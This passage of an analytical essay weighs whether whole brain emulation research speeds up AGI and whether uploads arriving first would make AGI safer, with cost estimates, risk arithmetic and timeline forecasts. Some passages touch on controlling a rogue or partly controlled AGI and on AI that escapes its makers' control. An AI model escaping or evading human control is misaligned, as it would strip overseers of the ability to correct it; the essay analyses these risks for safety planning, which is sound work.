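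Flourish is good evidence for the fourth step of the spillover argument, because investors are already paying for brain research in the hope of better AI. Its funding doesn't show whether the brain contains a mechanism that would improve on what engineers have. The company reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, but it made that forecast while raising money.

Flourish also gives emulation researchers a possible defence. The post's author concedes that if Flourish or a similar group found the dangerous algorithms first, an emulation project could add little to the danger. It might then make sense to race to finish an upload before anyone turned those algorithms into a powerful AI.

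### A day for a hundred million dollars

The memo's author tried to put a number on spillover, and estimated that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. Let *F* be neuroscience's share of AI progress, *S* the world's yearly spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience, and *T* the number of years until AGI. Over that time, neuroscience contributes *F* × *T* years of progress, and $100 million pays for a fraction $100 million / (*S* × *T*) of the neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives

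acceleration in years = F × $100 million / S

The number of years until AGI cancels out, because a longer wait gives neuroscience more time to contribute but makes the $100 million a smaller share of the total.

| | Neuroscience's share of AI progress | $100 million as a share of a year's neuroscience | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days |
| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days |
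| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days |

The 3% is a judgement. Neuroscience accounts for about 20% of the innovations on the memo's list over the field's whole history, if counted generously, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost none in the past five. The author thinks zero is the most likely value. The high figure allows for a rare breakthrough. A 20% chance each decade of a discovery that saved five years would save one year per decade on average, or 10%.

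The spending figure is uncertain, but this matters less than one might expect. Different parts of the memo give yearly totals of $0.5 billion, $1–2 billion and $2–4 billion, using slightly different definitions of basic neuroscience. Assuming a 3% share of AI progress, the lowest total gives about two days and the highest about a quarter of a day.

A more important assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as an average dollar spent on neuroscience. The post's author would reject this, and thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations soon, while an emulation project has to produce them to succeed. But for $100 million to bring AGI forward by a year, a dollar spent on emulation would have to help AI nearly 500 times as much as an average dollar spent on neuroscience.

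The central estimate is equivalent, on average, to a 1 in 2,400 chance that the money leads to one big discovery that brings AGI forward by five years. If the chance were 1%, the expected acceleration would be about 18 days. Past innovations are little help in choosing between these numbers, because none of them came from a working emulation of a learning brain.

The memo and the post also concern different amounts of progress. Most $100 million projects will get nowhere near a human emulation, whereas the post is about research that gets a good part of the way. At the memo's central rate, a $10 billion programme would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks, but there is no reason to expect the rate to stay constant if the most useful discoveries come late.

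Two developments would be good reasons to abandon the estimate. One would be a learning rule measured in real neurons that clearly outperformed the rules engineers had designed. The other would be a long stall in AI because systems couldn't do something brains do well, such as learning continuously without forgetting. Developers who now have little use for neuroscience would then start to search it for answers.

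### Would a map of the brain help AI developers?

A single figure for all emulation research leaves out large differences between its parts. Byrnes weakly agrees with the post that a project describing itself only as emulation research would probably do net harm. But he makes an exception for mapping the wiring of whole brains, which he argued in 2023 would help reduce the risk from AI. He defended this position in 2026 in a long exchange with the post's author.

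Byrnes is worried about the cortex's learning algorithm. He thinks researchers can discover it by studying one small patch, so a map of the whole brain would add little. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. A map is also a snapshot, so it might eventually show what an animal has learned, but not how the animal works out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge.

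A whole-brain map would help more with understanding the innate drives, by showing researchers which of the many groups of neurons behind them to study first. Byrnes thinks progress on these drives would help researchers shape AI's goals much more than it would improve AI's abilities.

The post acknowledges uncertainty about whether wiring maps alone would help AI developers. It expresses much more confidence that any project that reached a human emulation would have created dangerous abilities on the way than about which kind of research would create them. This uncertainty matters because funders usually have to choose between particular kinds of research.

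But the author distrusts the trade Byrnes proposes. Researchers have often accepted a little acceleration in return for a promised gain in safety, and the author thinks the results have been bad. Some of these trades may be good, but in the author's view, people who can't tell which ones should look for other approaches. Byrnes replies that somebody still has to examine each case, and that past failures are a reason to do so sceptically. He thinks the bar for accepting acceleration "should be high but not infinite".

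They disagree partly about time. The post gives AGI a better-than-even chance of being over 20 years away. It opposes shortening a 30-year pause by two years to gain an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment (making AI pursue the right goals), though it offers those numbers only as a rough illustration. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably come sooner, and doubts that governments could stop basic AI research everywhere. Even modest help with alignment is worth more to someone who expects only a short delay at best.

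Both could be wrong about how AI developers would use a map. Developers might train an artificial network to imitate recorded brain activity without understanding or copying the brain's wiring. On the way to a human upload, researchers would collect decades of scans and recordings from smaller brains, and machine-learning companies would surely try to use them. The main reason to expect little from the wiring itself is that evolution fitted it to biological neurons, so it may not suit artificial ones that behave differently.

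### Does uploading need less understanding?

People sometimes argue that uploading requires more detail about the brain than other routes but less understanding of it, so research into the brain's principles must do more to speed up other AI. The table shows my rough assessment of what each kind of research would contribute.

| Research | Upload | Generic emulation | Brain-inspired AGI | Likely value to other AI developers |
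|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and wiring maps | One person's whole brain | Several brains | Optional | Small |
| Neuron models | Essential | Essential | Optional | Uncertain |
| Update rules | Essential for learning | Essential for learning | Very useful | Large |
| Theory of the learning algorithm | Helpful | Helpful | Essential | Very large |
| Models of innate drives | Essential for lasting values | Essential for human values | Optional | Small for ability, larger for safety |

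AGI built from scratch needs none of these, although its developers could use any of them.

The argument is right about scans. A detailed scan of one volunteer would contain petabytes of information about that person, while a theory of how the cortex learns might fit into a short paper that anyone could read. There is also some evidence that complete access to a network doesn't quickly lead to understanding it. Researchers can record every internal value in a language model, but they still have no general theory of why it works.

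The argument fails for the update rules. An upload that runs for more than a few minutes needs them, and its makers would have to write them as working software. Another developer could copy that software into a new system and train the system without knowing why the software worked, so emulation research could speed up other AI through its code as well as its ideas.

Uploading may also require more understanding than its supporters expect. Byrnes thinks emulation without understanding is hopelessly inefficient. He claims the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 game *Pong* in real time by simulating a chip's individual transistors. The comparison isn't decisive, because neurons are far slower than transistors and modellers can simplify neurons, though only if they know which details matter.

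The main extra thing an upload needs, compared with a generic emulation, is a scan of one particular person. That scan is probably the part least useful to AI developers, so choosing uploads over generic emulations would do little to reduce spillover to other AI. A project that built a generic emulation first would already have created most of that spillover.

The answer also depends on what "first principles" means. If someone looks for the brain's principles in order to build brain-inspired AGI, other AI is the purpose of the work rather than an accidental spillover. Someone who works from mathematics and computer science contributes to AI directly, without drawing on the brain. Per dollar, searching for the brain's learning algorithm probably speeds up AI more than scanning does. But a finished upload would need both scanning and a working version of that algorithm, so the complete project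 could easily cause more spillover than a small theoretical one.

### Should nanoscale probes come first?

Eth would give priority to nanoscale neural probes, which look risky by Byrnes's reasoning. Eth identifies five trends that will influence which kind of AGI arrives first: conventional AI research, computing hardware, nanotechnology, neuroscience and nanoscale neural probes. Better hardware would help every route. Probes should favour emulation over brain-inspired AGI, which could be built with less detailed knowledge of the brain, and Eth argues that this advantage for emulation would make the world safer.

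Research that speeds up emulation more than brain-inspired AGI may still leave the AGI arriving first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that brain-inspired AGI is 20 years away and the first upload is 50 years away. Better probes might bring the AGI forward by five years and the upload by 20. The gap would shrink from 30 years to 15, but the AGI would still come first, and it would arrive in 15 years instead of 20. The probes would do good only if they also made the AGI safer or sped up emulation enough for the upload to come first.

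Probes would also record what a wiring map leaves out. They could track synapses as they change in a learning animal, which is the evidence someone would want when looking for the cortex's learning algorithm. Companies such as Flourish would therefore have good reason to buy the same probes.

If Byrnes is right that wiring maps reveal little about learning, they look like a safer investment than probes for now. Researchers who develop probes could use them first in the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they might learn about innate drives. But once the probes worked there, others could use them in the cortex.

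## Would it be safer if emulation came before AGI, and could it?

People who support emulation research despite the spillover usually hope that uploads would make AGI less dangerous to build. They don't expect uploads to replace AGI permanently. In a talk on emulation that presented joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that a world with uploads would be unstable. If human researchers can design AGI, uploaded researchers can design it faster, so such a world would lead either to AGI or to a lasting stop to AGI research. On this view, uploads matter mainly because they could change how the arrival of AGI turns out.

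### Uploads as AI researchers

Salamon thought uploads would probably improve the odds of a safe outcome, partly because they could think quickly. If several countries are racing to build AGI, the leader will be tempted to skip safety work in case a rival overtakes it. In Salamon's example, the leader is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If it uploads its researchers and runs them a thousand times faster than biological people, they will have 4,000 years of working time to develop careful safety measures.

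The 2026 memo gives five times human speed as the limit for an emulation on 20,000 chips. At that speed, a four-year lead would become 20 years. That would still be valuable, but few leaders in a race can count on being four years ahead. A four-month lead would become 20 months.

Uploads thinking a thousand times faster than people do now would experience four years as 4,000. They would have plenty of time for theory but could run few experiments, because a three-month training run would seem to them to last 250 years, and only 16 such runs would fit into the four years one after another.

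Salamon saw an advantage in this, because AI programs would seem slow to the uploads and be easier to track. She cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The joke depends on computers getting faster while people don't, but uploads would speed up along with the computers.

She also expected people to be able to prepare laws and institutions for uploads in advance, since uploads would be more or less human. Uploads might also be more cautious than we are, because they could live indefinitely and would already have seen one radical change. The second point seems weaker, because it is a guess about the psychology of people in a situation nobody has experienced.

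Eth adds that we would most want uploads of especially intelligent and ethical people to work on AGI. If they came from many cultures and cooperated well, he thinks they might begin to work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought faster. He concedes that a team of uploads might fail to build a safe AGI, but thinks biological people would in that case be even less likely to succeed.

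That comparison leaves out what the uploads' employers would want. Fast researchers can speed up the race to AGI as well as safety work. Eth himself notes that the economy Hanson describes would be much more competitive than ours, and that firms might treat safeguards as luxuries they couldn't afford. Uploads would make AGI safer only if enough of their extra working time went into safety. That is easier to arrange if one careful project controls all the uploads than if every competitor has its own.

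### Bostrom's three reasons

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers three reasons to think that emulations would be safer than other AI, and *Superintelligence 27* summarises them along with his doubts. One reason is that we understand how people behave, so we should be able to predict how emulations will perform. But this knowledge would help less with modified emulations. Bostrom also points out that engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand. The worry about modified emulations is as serious as it was, but the point about design is weaker now that companies build their leading systems by training.

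Another reason to want emulation first is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom doubts that an emulation accurate enough to do useful work would necessarily be accurate enough to inherit them. He also doubts that human nature is a good template, given how people often behave. These doubts matter most if emulations are going to run the world. Uploads who only did research on AGI would still need to be honest and careful, but other people could check some of their work.

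The remaining reason is that emulations might bring a slower take-off, giving people more time to respond. *Superintelligence 27* offers two possible explanations. Emulations might use computers inefficiently, so the hardware available when they arrived could run only a few. Or they might be faster and more numerous than people without being any cleverer.

*Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, a 2011 mailing list message, similarly argues that no single agent would be likely to gain a dominant share of resources, because emulations would be easy to copy or speed up but slow to make more intelligent. A possible exception is if one person's copies act as a group.

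According to the message, however, this work would be slow by the standards of "at least the emulation society". If emulations thought a thousand times faster than people, ten years of their time would pass in less than four days of ours. At five times human speed, those ten years would take two of ours. So the take-off would be slow for everyone else only if emulations were fairly slow.

Bostrom isn't convinced that the take-off would be slower, or that a slower one would be better overall. A slower take-off might be easier to control, but it would also make it more likely that several competing powers would emerge with none in charge, which seems bad to him. People who are more afraid of one group seizing control would see that outcome as a benefit.

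### Two dangerous transitions

Bostrom's main objection would apply even if all three advantages were real. The brain's architecture limits how far anyone could improve an emulation. AGI built from scratch has no such limit and would eventually be more powerful, so people would go on to build it. If emulation came first, humanity would therefore face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AGI. If AGI came first and turned out well, it could presumably help to manage emulations later, so only the arrival of AGI would be a serious danger.

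*Superintelligence 27* gives several reasons why AGI might be less dangerous if it arrived in a world that already had emulations. A new AGI would have less of an advantage over a society with many fast minds, and overseers closer to its own level would probably find it easier to control. Emulations could also lengthen the leading project's head start, so that it could develop AGI without much interference. People would also have reason to police large computers, since a thief could steal an uploaded person and run them. Those controls would make it harder for a rogue AGI to spread.

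Bostrom judges that emulation would probably reduce the danger of the first transition, but that the effect on total risk is unclear once the second is included. Eth expects the later shift to AGI to be much riskier than the shift to emulation, so he thinks the main question is how much emulations would reduce the danger from AGI.

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how large that reduction would have to be. Let *d* be the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe if nobody has built emulations. Let *e* be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes one, and *d′* the chance that AGI causes one after people have come through the arrival of emulations safely. People would then have to avoid a catastrophe twice, which has a probability of (1 − *e*)(1 − *d′*). Emulation first is safer when

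1 − (1 − e)(1 − d′) < d

The numbers in this table are purely illustrative.

| AGI without emulations (*d*) | Arrival of emulations (*e*) | AGI after emulations (*d′*) | Total risk with emulation first | Safer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 14.5% | Emulation first |
| 20% | 5% | 17% | About 21% | AGI first |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | About 29% | Emulation first |
| 4% | 5% | 2% | About 7% | AGI first |

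If AGI alone carries a 20% risk and emulations carry 5%, emulations have to cut the later risk from AGI by roughly a fifth, to below about 15.8%, to reduce the total risk. Halving the AGI risk would be more than enough, but reducing it only to 17% would leave the total slightly higher than with AGI alone.

Uploads halve the danger from AGI in three of the four rows, but this justifies the risk of an extra transition only where the danger was large to begin with. With *e* at 5%, *d* has to be above about 9.5%. This is one reason why *Superintelligence 27* lists pessimism about people's ability to control AGI among the views that favour promoting emulation.

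### When the attempt fails

A project that aims for emulation may produce something else. Bostrom thinks the work would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude emulation. Suppose that an attempt ends either with emulation first, at a total risk of 14.5%, or with brain-inspired AGI, at a risk of 40%. If *q* is the chance that it ends with brain-inspired AGI, the risk of making the attempt is

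0.40q + 0.145(1 − q)

This exceeds 20% once *q* is above about 22%. If uploads reduce the later risk from AGI only to 17%, the attempt is a bad idea even without spillover.

The 40% figure assumes that brain-inspired AGI is twice as dangerous as AGI built from scratch. That was easier to believe when people expected AGI built from scratch to have a clean design. If brain-inspired AGI carried a risk of 25%, the attempt would be worthwhile as long as *q* was below about 52%.

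An attempt to get emulation first would most likely end with a company building ordinary AGI while the project is still scanning mouse brains, which would leave the risk at 20%. With the original numbers, getting emulation first would lower the risk by 5.5 percentage points, while getting brain-inspired AGI first would raise it by 20. To lower the risk on average, an attempt therefore has to be more than about 3.6 times as likely to produce emulation first as brain-inspired AGI first. A project with a 5% chance of getting emulation first and a 2% chance of causing brain-inspired AGI would slightly raise the risk on average.

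Eth sets a stricter condition, favouring speeding up emulation only if this makes emulation more likely to come first without also making brain-inspired AGI more likely to come first. It isn't clear that anyone knows how to do this, because the main inputs to emulation also speed up brain-like AI, as Salamon pointed out. Her greatest uncertainty was whether people could make emulation come first, and she concluded only that the strategy was worth investigating.

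### Is the order still open?

In his 2026 essay for Asimov Press, Schons estimates that the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first emulation of a human brain could cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic, and they assume that someone first emulates the brain of an animal with fewer than a million neurons.

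His margins of error are wide. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. The human one could take an extra 20 to 50 years, delaying it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Even the budget of tens of billions depends on further savings, because elsewhere in the essay he extrapolates from mice to estimate about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone.

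Current projects are at a much earlier stage. The US National Institutes of Health is funding an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, and to have the infrastructure for a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain by 2033. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to reduce the risks from AI, but he now says he is less sure it could help, because AI is developing so quickly.

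Forecasts for AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. One of the faster ones comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Such a system might not match people at every kind of thinking, but it could do much of the work that Salamon wanted uploads to do.

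*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a much later forecast. Its definition is demanding: AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert on its panel gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. Together, the experts' two figures imply a roughly 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2050.

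If Clark is right, emulation has no realistic chance of coming first. On the institute's forecast, either could come first, since Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation falls within a few years of the median date for AGI. But this compares the best case for emulation with only a median case for AGI. If emulation took even 20 years longer, it would arrive well after AGI. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

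*Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey from early 2025, reports higher odds, but for digital minds of any kind, not just brain emulations. The 67 specialists surveyed gave median chances of 20% that digital minds would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. A digital mind was defined as any computer system that has subjective experiences and can fare well or badly to at least roughly the same degree as a typical human, so a conscious language model would count. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, but they expected machine learning to produce the first digital minds.

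The survey therefore suggests an upper limit on the probability of conscious emulations, not a date for them. If there is a 50% chance of any digital mind by 2050, the chance of a conscious human emulation by then is at most 50%, and must be a good deal lower if most of that 50% comes from machine learning. Most respondents (89%) thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. The survey report cautions that they may have answered this way more because they were confident AGI is near than because they believed it has to come first. It also notes that people who take digital minds seriously were probably overrepresented in the sample.

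### If AGI comes first

AGI could speed up emulation. Salamon raised the possibility of using a partly controlled AGI to create emulations, which would then help build a more advanced AGI safely. For this to work, emulation would only have to come before the most dangerous systems.

The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. It estimates that emulation would take at least about a year even with AGI's help. AI could trace the neurons and design the experiments, but cell growth and chemical reactions would still take time. Neurons grown in dishes to study learning, for example, would need months to mature. Researchers would need some results from those experiments before they could usefully test an emulated mouse, and the emulated mouse would have to work before they cut up a human brain. Preparing that brain would take several more weeks, however many microscopes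 they had.

According to the memo, the whole process might take six months if everything worked the first time and somebody spent around $10 billion on equipment. More than 12 months is more realistic, and a careful laboratory might also want to test the method on monkeys. Checking how the emulation changes over time would add to this, since observing five years of change would take a year even at five times human speed.

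Schons doubts that AI will speed up every part of the work. He describes dozens of steps, each of which can fail and depends on earlier ones. Much of the skill comes from years of practice in the laboratory. Scientists could also discover that they need to measure hundreds of kinds of molecules instead of a few. A year therefore seems to be the minimum time the work would take.

Relying on AGI to build the emulation would also require people to trust the AGI, which would trace the wiring, work out the update rules and probably write the tests. If they couldn't trust it to build a more powerful AI, they would have little reason to trust it with the parts that determine the emulation's values. Independent groups could repeat the work, but this would take longer, and the groups might all be using similar AI systems.

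### Which kind of emulation would arrive in time?

The case for emulation first is about uploads. Salamon defined emulation as copying specific people so exactly that each copy would have the original's goals and behaviour. But Schons's dates are for a generic emulation. He expects modellers to combine data from many brains, and calls the flawless transfer of a whole identity "yet another step up the speculation ladder". So an emulation that arrived in the late 2040s would probably not be the kind Shulman and Salamon had in mind.

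A generic emulation would be much less useful as an AI researcher than an upload of an experienced researcher, which could start work once it had passed its tests. A generic emulation with generated wiring would need years of upbringing and study while AI development continued. One with a donor's wiring might start with some adult skills, but there would be no record of how it behaved under pressure.

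A generic emulation could also help as a scientific instrument. Schons wants emulations mainly for this purpose, for instance to try out some mental-health experiments on a computer before running them on living subjects. Researchers could also switch an emulation's innate drives on and off to see which made it care about others, then try to give an AGI something similar. The emulation wouldn't need to be trustworthy, but if it were conscious, these experiments could seriously harm it.

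Some people hope that AI developers could study any emulation as a working example of human values. The memo's author doubts that developers need one, given what language models have already learned from text and what researchers can learn by interviewing living people. Developers would also have to study several emulations if people's values differ widely.

A generic emulation is more likely than an upload to come before AGI, but it would probably reduce the risk from AGI by less than a team of uploads would. It might also be more dangerous when it arrived, because its makers would know less about its character. If the risk from the emulation itself (*e*) were 8% and the remaining risk from AGI (*d′*) were 17%, the total risk would be nearly 24%, compared with 20% for going straight to AGI.

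### What would a long halt change?

A long halt in AI development would give emulation its best chance of coming first. The halt would probably have to last decades if governments stopped AI at its present level. It might have to last only a few years if they stopped AI just short of superintelligence and let neuroscientists use the systems that already existed. The memo's author considers a global halt of this kind the most favourable case for investing in emulation.

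Even then, the author calculates that spending money on emulation before AGI would achieve little. An investment of $100 million might bring emulation forward by 0.3 months, or about nine days, because later AI could redo most of the work much faster. Those nine days would matter only if the halt collapsed during them. If the chance of collapse each month is *h*, emulation takes *T* months and the money saves Δ months, the probability of this is roughly

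h × Δ × exp(−hT)

The probability is highest when the halt's expected length, 1/*h*, equals the time needed to build an emulation. With *T* at 12 months and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is about 0.9%. The author lowers this to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be that favorable, and puts the chance of a halt in which emulations would be useful at 1%. If having emulations in time then reduces the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, spending the $100 million lowers that risk by about three in a million.

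The result would be different if the halt began before AI could do most of the research. Suppose emulation would then take 25 years, and work done now would cut that to 23. The work would matter only if the halt ended between years 23 and 25. If the halt had a constant chance of collapse, the probability of this would be at most about 3%, and only if the halt's expected length were about 25 years. If the expected length were five years, the probability would be about 0.3%, and the halt would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 25 years.

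A halt could also stop emulation by accident. Governments might enforce the halt by limiting how many AI chips anyone could connect, and an emulation that needed 20,000 chips would look just like the projects they were trying to prevent. They would have to exempt emulation and then make sure nobody used the exempted computers to train AI. The halt would also need to cover partial emulations, because of the spillover that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes.

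A ban on creating digital minds would apply to conscious emulations as well as conscious AI. The specialists in *Futures with Digital Minds* had mixed views on a ban lasting until 2040 but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare and might indirectly make AI safer. Opponents feared that it would delay work on safeguards, and that people would still create digital minds later, when more was at stake.

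A long halt would make generic emulation more useful, because researchers would have time to raise an emulation, study it for years and perhaps build an upload. It would also reduce the need for either, since biological human researchers could spend the same years making AGI safer. If they reduced the risk from AGI from 20% to 12%, and uploads then halved the remaining risk, the total risk with emulation first would be 10.7%. Emulation would lower the total risk by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 5.5 without the halt.

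Waiting also has drawbacks. People who care mainly about those alive today have a reason to want advanced technology soon, because it might save some of those lives. A longer wait leaves more time for other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war. If the combined chance of these were 0.1% a year, extending the halt by about 15 years to wait for uploads would cancel the gain of 1.3 points.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom considers the danger of waiting small compared with the danger from AI, but Kenzi Amodei disagrees. Astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, so something may prevent most civilisations from spreading through space. AI that escaped its makers' control probably isn't the explanation, because it would spread visibly too. Amodei therefore thinks other dangers, including unknown ones that might come before AGI, deserve more weight. If so, halting AGI development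 until emulation is ready would be riskier than Bostrom assumes.
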